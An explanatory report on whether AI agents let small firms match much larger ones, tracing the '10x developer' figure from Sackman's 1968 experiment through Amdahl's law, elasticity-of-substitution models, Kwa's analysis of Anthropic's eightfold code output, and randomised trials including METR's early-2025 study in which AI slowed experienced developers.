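# Can AI tools let small firms do the work of much larger ones? The evidence on "10x developer" and "100x salesperson" claims

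## The claim, its origins and what would make it true

Since about 2023, founders, investors and software vendors have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) lets a small company do work that used to take a large one. They are mostly referring to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step jobs with little human input, such as writing and testing code, contacting possible customers or answering support requests. Advocates usually express the gain as a multiplier, such as "10x developer" or "100x salesperson". By this they mean someone who produces ten or a hundred times as much with AI as without it. The multiplier means little unless it is clear whether it applies to one task, one worker or a whole firm.

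Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, made perhaps the strongest version of the argument in *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work* (2025). A large company can move people between projects, pay for experiments and hire good lawyers or marketers whenever it needs them. A small one has to choose between improving the product, supporting customers, managing its finances and finding buyers. Levie argues that AI agents make all of these cheap enough that the small firm no longer has to choose. He concludes that every business now has "the talent and resources of a Fortune 500 company 10 years ago" (quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land). On this argument, a firm of ten can match a firm of a hundred because agents supply the engineering, sales and support labour it could never have afforded.

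Levie compares small firms with the big companies of ten years ago. Today's big companies can buy the same agents, so a small firm could match that older standard and still trail its larger rivals by as much as before. Levie also expects agents to work mostly on things nobody does today. His examples, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, are contracts that would have gone unreviewed and marketing campaigns that would never have started. Firms tend to leave undone the work that is worth least to them, so ten times the work need not bring ten times the value.

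For ten people to fully match a hundred, the firm's entire output would have to rise tenfold with the same staff, including the work that agents do badly or not at all. The quality would also have to be good enough that customers still pay. Some founders make the case more carefully. In *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, Teo (2026), who runs an AI-based luxury shopping company, describes firms that try to grow without adding staff at the same rate. He concedes that the early findings do not prove smaller teams are always more productive.

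### Where "10x programmer" comes from

The tenfold figure is much older than AI agents. It comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), an experiment designed to test whether programmers debug faster "online", typing directly at a shared computer, or "offline", handing in a job and waiting for the result. Twelve professionals with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the only path through a 20-by-20 maze. The researchers split them at random into two groups of six. One group debugged the algebra program online and the maze program offline, and the other did the reverse. Each offline run had an imposed two-hour wait. Timing stopped when a program handled a standard set of test inputs without errors.

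Online debugging was faster, but the researchers found the differences between individuals more striking. On the algebra program, the slowest programmer needed 170 hours of debugging and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. On the maze, the figures were 26 hours and 1 hour. Sackman and colleagues wrote that such differences were typically "an order of magnitude", or about tenfold.

That ratio compares the best programmer with the worst, whereas people who talk about a 10x programmer usually mean ten times the average. Most of the twelve programmers were fairly close together, with a long tail of slow ones, and the researchers recommended finding tests to weed out the slow ones rather than searching for brilliant ones.

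Replying to a first report of the same experiment, Lampson (1967) complained that the meaning of its numbers had not been considered. Dickey (1981), in *Programmer Variability*, went back to the raw data, which the widely read 1968 paper had left out. The programmer who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, while the one who took 6 hours had worked online in a higher-level language. After accounting for those differences, Dickey found a range of only 5 to 1 between programmers. By then the larger figure had spread from a remark at a 1968 NATO conference to the trade press, and then to textbooks.

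Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, made a similar correction but got a somewhat higher ratio. Among people who worked under the same condition, the largest gap was 14 to 1, or 9.5 to 1 without those who had programmed in assembly language. "Order of magnitude" is therefore just about accurate for these twelve people. More fundamentally, Prechelt objected to comparing extremes at all, because with enough participants somebody will always take a little longer, and the ratio can grow almost without limit. He therefore assembled 1,491 measurements of working time on 61 software tasks and compared the typical member of the slower half with the typical member of the faster half. The ratio was usually about 2 to 1. Most of the participants were students with similar training, and Prechelt allowed that the spread might be wider in working life, though the ratio was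 1.9 to 1 in a 1984 field study of 166 professional developers.

The popular phrase "10x developer" is closest to a comparison between a very good programmer and a typical one. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) makes this comparison using another of Prechelt's datasets. The programmer at the 90th percentile was 3.7 times as fast as the one at the 50th, while the fastest Java programmer was 17 times as fast as the slowest.

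None of these ratios bears directly on AI, because Sackman and the later critics compared people with one another, while the claim about AI compares the same person with and without a tool. The original 1966 experiment also tested a tool, the online computer, but almost nobody remembers the result. Dickey put the gain at about 2.5 times, mostly because online programmers avoided the two-hour wait.

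### From programmers to salespeople

The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz applied the phrase to sales on 12 January 2024 in *The 10x Salesperson* (Tunguz, 2024), which imagines someone who books ten times as much business as the next-best colleague. The comparison is still between people, with AI as the cause of the gap. Tunguz estimates that automating research, emails and call notes might save an hour a day, or about 15% of a salesperson's time. He gets from there to a tenfold gain by assuming that software can research ten prospects at once, where a person researches one. He offers this as a prediction and gives no data. It holds only if research is what limits sales. If the limit is the number of buyers who want the product, or the hours a salesperson can spend talking to them, researching ten times as many prospects will not produce ten times the bookings.

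By November 2024 a vendor was selling the multiplier as a product. 11x (2024), a company that makes AI agents for sales teams, announced a $50 million funding round in a press release. In it the chief executive, Hasan Sukkar, promised that "each new digital worker will replace the work of 11 full-time employees". The sentence is about future products. For the existing ones 11x gave narrower figures: response rates three times those of human sales development representatives, the staff who find possible customers and book meetings, and replies to enquiries "up to 10x faster". (The company later faced accusations, which Pavilion, a community for sales executives, covered in its newsletter, of naming customers it did not have.)

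Some of the people making the claim run AI agents themselves. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, replaced most of a sales team with them. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *We replaced our sales team with 20 AI agents*, 1.2 people now manage 20 agents that do the work of ten salespeople. On SaaStr, however, Lemkin says the agents outperform a middling salesperson but not the best ones. Another practitioner, who managed an early AI rollout for sales and marketing teams at the software company Asana, leaves open in *The 10x Rep* whether one person could reliably sell $10 million of software a year.

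The phrase "100x salesperson" has no known originator, and no study supports it. Sales claims with a named source come from investors, vendors and people who run AI agents in their own businesses, and the highest are around 10x or 11x.

### The one-person billion-dollar company

The best-known forecast applies the idea to a whole firm. *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, from an interview with the Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian. Altman described a betting pool among technology executives on the year in which the first one-person company worth a billion dollars would appear, which he said "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has since said that it could happen before the end of 2026, Eastern Eye reported. By November 2026 a more modest version, with a million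 dollars in place of a billion, was also circulating. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes entrepreneurs whose agents answer sales emails and monitor the accounts.

Some very small firms were valuable before these tools existed. Confino lists Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012, and the dating site Plenty of Fish, which made $10 million in profit in 2008 with its founder as the only employee. Both made consumer software, which a firm can build once and serve to millions of people. One of Confino's interviewees, the startup founder Dan Sutera, expected some future winners to qualify only because the contractors they hire do not count as staff.

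Medvi, the closest candidate so far, fits that description. It is an American middleman for weight-loss drugs with two employees, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother. Altman wrote that he appeared to have won the bet, according to a New York Times report carried by The Star as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion company* (2026). The same report notes that Medvi also uses contractors and has no official valuation. The $1.8 billion in the title is the company's expected revenue for 2026, not its value. The research firm Forrester judged in *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* that the story looks less promising on closer inspection.

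### Five quantities behind one "10x"

Much of the confusion comes from people using the same number for different things. At least five quantities go by the name of "10x":

- Task speedup is how many times faster one task gets done with AI. The promise by 11x of replies "up to 10x faster" is of this kind, and a fast reply does not make a firm ten times as productive, because the rest of the work still takes as long as it did.
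- Volume of output is a count of things produced. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said he had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported. To turn that into a multiplier, one would need his daily count without Claude.
- Value of output is what the things produced are worth to whoever pays for them. Tunguz's salesperson, who books ten times as much business, would be an example.
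- Worker productivity is the value a person produces per hour over the whole job, including the parts that AI does not speed up. Lemkin's 1.2 people doing the work of ten would be a multiplier of about 8, provided that the work is equally good and the hours are the same.
- Revenue per employee is a firm's yearly revenue divided by its staff. PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* sets Medvi beside its larger competitor Hims & Hers, which took in $2.4 billion with 2,442 employees. That is roughly $1 million each, against $900 million each at Medvi.

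The Medvi comparison gives a multiplier of about 900, but this does not measure productivity, because revenue per employee leaves out the contractors and suppliers who do part of the work. For a middleman, that part can be very large. Revenue per employee is popular because anyone can compute it from two public numbers. Worker productivity is a much closer test of the claim that ten people can do the work of a hundred, but it is much harder to measure.

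### What a test of the claim needs

Any multiplier compares what a person or firm produces with AI to what they would have produced without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. Suppose a founder using AI agents earns $10 million in a year. Plenty of Fish earned as much in 2008 without them, so the result alone cannot show how much the agents added.

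A randomised experiment is the most reliable way to estimate a counterfactual. Researchers assign people, tasks or firms to AI or no AI by chance, much as Sackman and colleagues formed their two groups. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a later difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the tool. Without random assignment, the people who adopt AI first may be more skilled or ambitious than the rest, and would have done better anyway.

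That is one form of selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases measured are not typical. Altman's betting pool is an extreme example. Fortune (2026) cited estimates in May that more than 41 million Americans now run a business alone. The most successful of them will look astonishing whether or not AI helps the rest. Prechelt distrusted the ratio of best to worst for the same reason.

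Even a well-run experiment gives an uncertain answer, especially with few participants. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes compatible with the data. The usual level is 95%, which means that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose an experiment estimates a multiplier of 1.3, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.8. That result is compatible with a slight slowdown or a large gain, but not with a multiplier of 10 for that task and tool. The interval accounts only for random variation, so it doesn't correct for an unusual sample or an unrealistic task.

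There are several kinds of evidence on AI and small firms. Economic theory shows how a gain on one task carries through to a job and then to a company. Randomised experiments have tested AI's effects on software developers, on selling and on small firms as a whole. Records of shipped code cover far more developers than any experiment, but those developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Surveys and transcripts of people working with AI provide estimates of time saved. Data on staff and revenue show how firms built around AI differ from others, and companies also publish accounts of their own results. Because research takes months to run and publish, most of the measurements concern tools from 2025 and early 2026, and AI companies have released stronger ones since.

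## From a faster task to a more productive firm

A programmer who writes code four times as fast with AI still spends part of the week on other work, and colleagues still have to review, sell and support what the programmer builds. Standard formulas from computing and economics show how much of the gain remains after each step, and why people who start from the same speedup can arrive at very different productivity multipliers.

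### Amdahl's law

The simplest formula comes from computer hardware. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made an argument about how far extra processors can speed up a program, which engineers now know as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work gets s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The overall speedup is the time a job originally took divided by the time it takes with AI. Suppose AI speeds up 70% of a worker's week and leaves the other 30%, such as meetings and calls with customers, unchanged. If the 70% goes ten times faster, the week's work takes 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37 of a week, so the worker is 2.7 times as fast overall. If it goes a hundred times faster, the worker is still only about 3.26 times as fast. Even if that work took no time at all, the remaining 30% would limit the overall speedup to about 3.3 times.

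By this arithmetic, AI can make a developer ten times as productive only if it covers at least 90% of the job, and 90% is enough only if that part then takes no time. To make a salesperson 100 times as productive, it must cover at least 99%, which leaves 24 minutes of a 40-hour week for everything AI does not speed up. Tunguz himself estimates that automation might save 15% of a salesperson's time, which would make the salesperson about 1.2 times as productive.

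Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post about the company's use of its own models, reports that human review became a bottleneck as staff pushed more AI-written code. Similarly, employees outside engineering who worked with AI came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

### When the mix of work can change

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed workload. A programmer who can write code four times as fast will probably write more of it, and may drop other work to do so. John Gustafson made the equivalent point about computers in 1988, when he observed that people with more processors run bigger problems. How much this helps depends on whether the extra code can make up for the other work that doesn't get done.

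Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, explained the idea in a July 2026 note with two pairs of goods. Left and right shoes have an elasticity near zero, because a second left shoe is useless without a second right one. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, since either will do. The usual way to build this into a model is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

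Y = [β·C^ρ + (1 − β)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the value of everything the worker produces, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that went on code before AI. If AI makes coding g times as fast per hour, does nothing for the rest, and the worker divides the day in the best possible way both before and after, the worker's multiplier is

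multiplier = [β·g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

This formula becomes Amdahl's law when the elasticity is zero, and it approaches a simpler formula, g^β, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, as the elasticity approaches one.

Take a job that is half coding, and let AI make the coding half four times as fast. The formula then gives three answers:

| Elasticity | Time on code afterwards | Code produced | Other work produced | Worker's multiplier |
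| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (both halves must grow together) | 20% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 4 times | unchanged | 2.0 |
| 2 (code easily replaces other work) | 80% | 6.4 times | 0.4 times | 2.5 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same tool as making workers 1.6, 2 or 2.5 times as productive, depending on the kind of job. The worker in the bottom row produces 6.4 times as much code, but partly by neglecting everything else, so the amount of code overstates the 2.5-fold increase in the value of the work.

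The elasticity matters even more for a tenfold claim. Suppose AI speeds up only coding, which is half the job. At an elasticity of zero, no speedup is large enough, because the multiplier cannot exceed 2. Coding would have to be 100 times faster under Cobb-Douglas (an elasticity of 1) and 19 times faster at an elasticity of 2. A founder who both builds and sells a product is probably near the low end of that range, since a second product does little for someone with no time to find buyers for the first.

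### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The largest published test of this reasoning uses Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic reports in a post that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The post's introduction gives the baseline as 2021–2025 instead; output per engineer had been flat from 2021 through 2024. Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the merged code as of May. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that eight is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

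To measure the true gain, Kwa estimated the worker's multiplier, which is how many times faster researchers without AI would have to work, at everything they do, to be as productive as they are with it. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under Cobb-Douglas, the multiplier is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

One would expect that answer to move a lot with the elasticity, as it did in the case of the half-coding job. It hardly moves at all:

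| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour needed to explain eightfold output | Share of time spent coding | Researcher's multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The results differ because someone who knows only the hourly speedup has to guess how people rearranged their time, whereas the amount of code they produced already reflects it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved away from coding, so producing eight times as much code implies an enormous hourly speedup, which frees plenty of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same output. In the estimate of overall productivity, the size of the speedup and the ease of substitution therefore roughly offset each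 other.

They cancel this closely only by coincidence. Kwa shows that when the elasticity rises by one unit from around 1, the logarithm of the multiplier changes by approximately β(1 − β)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M], where M is the increase in code output. The bracket is zero when M is e², or 7.39, and 0.08 when M is 8, which makes the effect about 2%.

For claims about much larger output, the result depends heavily on the elasticity. In the same model, a developer who produces 100 times as much code has a multiplier of 3.8 at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 under Cobb-Douglas and 26 at an elasticity of 2. Even if a hundredfold rise in code were measured perfectly, the gain in value would therefore be uncertain by a factor of almost seven.

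The data also rule out the strictest version of Amdahl's law for this workplace. If code and other work had to grow in exact proportion, researchers who had spent half their time coding could never use more than twice as much code, however fast coding became. Eightfold code output would then be impossible unless people were writing useless code. An elasticity of 0.3 would require coding to be about 114 times faster and researchers to spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible.

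The weak point is the assumption that coding took up half the job. Kwa chose that share as roughly the median of what colleagues thought reasonable, acknowledged substantial uncertainty about it, and did not vary it. Under Cobb-Douglas, the multiplier falls from 2.8 to 1.9 if coding took up 30% of the job and rises to 4.3 if it took up 70%. This range is far wider than the one produced by varying the elasticity.

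#### Verbose code and barely useful code

All of this treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to a line from 2024. Kwa first relaxes this assumption by supposing that AI helps most with low-stakes code, such as quick scripts, and less with code where mistakes have serious consequences. If low-stakes work was half of all coding before AI, the eightfold total could combine a speedup of about 23 times on low-stakes code with one of only 2.8 times on the rest. The researcher's multiplier then falls to about 2.5, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 across the mixes Kwa considers plausible.

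AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment with open-source developers, people who could use AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, a figure near the middle of that range, then real output rose 4.4-fold rather than eightfold, and the multiplier is between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the baseline. Code per person then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the baseline over the next two quarters, so the switch from human to AI style cannot account for most of the rise.

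Barely useful code is harder to account for. Kwa describes METR staff building a visualiser for the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Nobody would have written this code by hand. The CES model allows for some of this, since each extra unit of code adds less value than the one before. But the model also assumes that people stop coding once another use of their time would be worth more, and they may carry on because coding with AI is fun.

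Kwa's central guess is a multiplier of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. A speedup of only 1.3 on non-coding work would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Nate Rush, a METR colleague who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave a real increase in code of around 2.5 times. Under Cobb-Douglas, that gives a multiplier of only about 1.6. Rush also objected to concluding so much from a single metric, which seems fair because nobody outside Anthropic can check how much of the new code is useful.

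### Why the company sped up less than its researchers

In April 2026, the first month of the quarter Kwa analysed, Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Kwa quotes its description of the effect on the company as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace". This is compatible with Kwa's multiplier of 2.5, which is an estimate of how much more each researcher gets done. Anthropic was describing how quickly its models improve, which depends only partly on researchers.

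AI research also depends on computing power. As Anthropic argues in the system card, a researcher with ten times as many ideas still has to test them on a limited stock of chips. Its technical staff reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold, but the company estimated that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, based on how progress responds to researchers' output. When the company followed up early reports that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, some of the contributions proved smaller than first reported. In certain cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

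Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in response, puts rough numbers on the link:

pace of research = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If researchers work 2.8 times as fast with the same stock of chips, the pace of research rises about 1.8 times. Greenblatt adds that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than research, so overall progress speeds up only roughly 1.5 times. Doubling it would require researchers to work more than five times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Anthropic evidently uses less generous ones, since it thought a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing. Greenblatt was also more sceptical about the workers' own speedup, and guessed that AI made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as fast.

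The April statement is now out of date. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic still said AI had made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". A METR team with access to internal data then concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine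 most of the reasoning.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is below half. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more chips for them, and those chips account for part of the acceleration. If that is right, it weakens the case that AI lets small firms catch up, since a firm of ten would need money for the chips as well as the AI.

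The amount of code rose eightfold while what the company was trying to achieve roughly doubled, though the baselines for the two figures don't quite match.

### Ten people against a hundred

Anthropic nevertheless makes the tenfold claim about companies in general. It writes that as today's models spread, a company of 100 can "increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one", with each employee directing many agents. If AI development itself becomes largely automated, Anthropic expects that 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The post offers no calculation for either figure.

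Amdahl's law also applies to firms, with departments in place of tasks. Suppose a company has four developers, who become 2.5 times as productive, and six people in sales, support and administration, who become 1.2 times as productive. If all these kinds of work have to grow together, the company can get about 1.5 times as much done, provided the developers spend the time they save on selling and answering customers. If they can't or won't, the company gets only 1.2 times as much done, because the other departments limit its growth.

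Large firms spend a lot of time on internal communication, which gives small firms an advantage that comparing headcounts leaves out. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made this argument about software teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 links between its members. A team of ten has 45 links and a team of a hundred has 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

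Real companies avoid most of this by dividing people into teams. A hundred people in ten teams of ten, where only the team leaders talk across teams, have 495 links. But they lose time to managers, meetings and waiting for approval. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm of 100 loses 30% of its working time this way and the firm of ten loses 10%. The large firm is left with the equivalent of 70 people and the small one with nine. To match the large firm, the small one needs a multiplier of 70/9, or about 7.8, instead of 10.

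That is a real advantage, though not nearly enough by itself. With a multiplier of 2.5 for every employee, the ten would produce as much as an ordinary firm of roughly 25 to 32 people. Even that multiplier is generous, because Kwa's guess concerns researchers at a leading AI company. For ten people to match a hundred at that multiplier, the large firm would have to waste more than three-quarters of its time.

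AI may also shrink the small firm's advantage. Agents that summarise meetings, search old documents and answer colleagues' questions are most useful where people lose the most time to these tasks. If they halved the loss in both firms, the large firm would have the equivalent of 85 people and the small one 9.5, and the multiplier needed would rise from 7.8 to 8.9. Someone at the small firm would also have to coordinate its agents by setting their tasks and checking the results.

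### What size still buys

Comparing firms by headcount also leaves out costs that stay the same whatever a firm's size. A $50,000 security audit is 5% of revenue for a firm with $1 million in sales and 0.5% for one with $10 million. AI can cut the hours spent preparing for the audit, but not the auditor's fee or the need for somebody to take legal responsibility. In software these fixed costs matter less than they once did, and AI probably lowers the largest of them, the cost of building the product. That helps the small firm, but it also helps everyone else who wants to build the same product.

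Large companies have other assets that agents do not supply. Buyers know their names, and years of customer records give their AI tools more to work with. A firm with a hundred employees can also have a full-time lawyer or security engineer. Levie argues that agents now give everyone some of every specialist's expertise, which is plausible for routine questions. But firms also pay specialists to notice when an answer that looks right is wrong, and a generalist with an agent may miss the error.

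Money may be the hardest input to replace. A firm needs it to run large numbers of agents, to survive a bad year, and to pay for advertising or inventory before any revenue comes in. A shortage of money limits how much a firm gains from having more of another input, as a shortage of chips does at Anthropic.

Small teams have particular trouble selling to large organisations. SaaStr points to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool and had almost 100 people in sales and related roles within a few months of starting to build the team. One would expect an AI company like this to be among the firms most able to leave that work to software. SaaStr also thinks that customers increasingly expect several products from one supplier, whereas most of the small teams it has seen have a single big one. It accepts that some teams of 20 to 40 have reached very large revenues with AI products, but doubts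 that all of them can keep competing this way. Instagram, the favourite precedent for small teams, had one product, no sales team and a network that grew more useful with every new user.

### Rivals have the same tools

In practice, the large firm can buy the same agents on the same day as the small one, though the comparison so far has assumed that only the small firm adopts AI. In the example with coordination losses, the ten-person firm had about 13% of the hundred-person firm's productive capacity before AI. If AI triples everyone's output in both firms, that share stays at 13%. If it multiplies the small firm's output by five and the large firm's by two, the share rises to 32%. To match the large firm's capacity, the small firm needs a multiplier 7.8 times as large as its rival's. If the large firm's multiplier is 2.5, the small firm's must be more than 19.

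Large firms can also use their gains to grow. RevenueCat, which helps app makers manage subscriptions, holds about 40% of its market. After AI tools made its developers more productive, it kept them and hired more, according to SaaStr, whose investment fund was an early backer of the company. SaaStr roughly estimates that a firm that doubles each engineer's output and then doubles its number of engineers moves four times as fast. Coordination costs make that a little too optimistic, but a competitor that used the same gain to cut its payroll would still fall behind.

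The gap between small and large firms closes only if small firms gain more from the same tools. They might, because a developer at a large company typically spends more of the week on meetings, reviews and approvals, which AI speeds up least. Suppose AI makes coding ten times faster, and coding is 80% of the job at the small firm but 50% at the large one. By Amdahl's law, the small firm's developer becomes 3.6 times as fast and the large firm's 1.8 times. The small firm gains about twice as much from the same tool, but it would need to gain 7.8 times as much to close the gap.

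Small firms also have more valuable work for AI agents to do. A company of a hundred already has people to read its contracts and run its marketing, so its agents start on tasks it hadn't thought worth a salary. A company of ten may have nobody doing those jobs, and even mediocre help could be worth a lot. New firms can arrange their work around agents from the beginning, without old software to maintain or departments that would lose from the change. And small firms don't have to match a large rival at everything, because they can serve one kind of customer well with a fraction of the rival's output.

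A large firm, however, can pay specialists to set up its agents, connect them to its own data and train everyone else, and it spreads the cost over many more employees. Some of the small firm's advantage also comes only from adopting tools earlier. If a ten-person firm adopts a tool a year before a larger rival, it may win customers in that year, but the difference in productivity disappears once the rival catches up, unless something about being small preserves it.

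A small firm's most serious competitors may be other small firms. If AI lets ten people build what used to take fifty, many teams of ten will be able to do it, and they will compete on price. Each team could then be several times as productive as a similar team was in 2023 but earn little more per employee, because most of the gain would go to its customers.

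## Randomised experiments with software developers

Estimating the multiplier for a whole job with Amdahl's law requires knowing how much AI speeds up coding. Researchers have run randomised experiments on this since 2022, when the best-known AI tool for programmers was GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a person typed. The largest gain in the well-known trials is a little over twofold, and in the most detailed trial, which tested tools from early 2025, AI made people slower. The researchers have since struggled to repeat that trial because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

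### Early trials of GitHub Copilot

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95 professionals took part in the spring of 2022 and that "55.8% faster" means Copilot users needed 55.8% less time. They therefore worked about 2.3 times as fast, since 1/(1 − 0.558) ≈ 2.3. A tenfold speedup would require 90% less time.

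The task probably favoured the tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that a very basic server is unlike most software work, and that AI models have probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Three of the four people who ran the Copilot experiment worked at Microsoft or GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI users were about 21% faster on a set task at Google, a much smaller gain.

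*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of Copilot on everyday work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the trials themselves, giving some engineers the tool before everyone else. Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%. The researchers counted tasks by pull requests, and a developer can raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

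Some company trials appear to contradict this result. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites two earlier field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests. One is the workplace trial by Butler and Suh's team, and the other is an early report by Cui's team, from before the three trials were combined. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives that report's estimates as 12.9–21.8% more pull requests per week at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% more at Accenture. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears, because these estimates were positive but too noisy to distinguish from zero until the researchers pooled more data. Both null results also concern Copilot, so they provide little evidence about agents that can carry out a whole task.

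### METR's first trial

Becker and Rush's team at METR wanted to test AI on real work without relying on counts of code. In early 2025 they recruited 16 experienced developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and had an average of 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for accepting changes.

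Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers had defined each task before the coin flip, so nobody could make AI look better by splitting a task into smaller pieces afterwards. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported the total time they spent, including time on changes that reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

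The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. (The raw averages differ by 34%, but by the developers' own forecasts the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.)

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A job that would have taken an hour without AI actually took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken 48. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI even after dozens of hours of using it. Someone who sincerely reports being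 1.25 times as fast with AI may therefore be slower, which is a serious problem for any multiplier based on a founder's impression.

#### Why an optional tool slowed people down

The slowdown is odd because developers who were allowed to use AI could leave it off whenever they expected it to be useless. They must have misjudged when it would help, or preferred easier work to faster work. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI among the five likely causes of the slowdown. They found only mixed evidence that developers were trading speed for ease, although some participants said that working with AI took less effort.

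Unreliable output was another likely cause. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The screen recordings show that they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI (4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (9%).

The remaining three causes concern the setting. The developers knew their projects so well that AI could tell them little, the projects were large and complicated, and much of what makes a change acceptable was never written down. The researchers considered 21 possible explanations. They found mixed, unclear or no evidence for ten and evidence against six, and they warn that the data are too thin to single out any one explanation.

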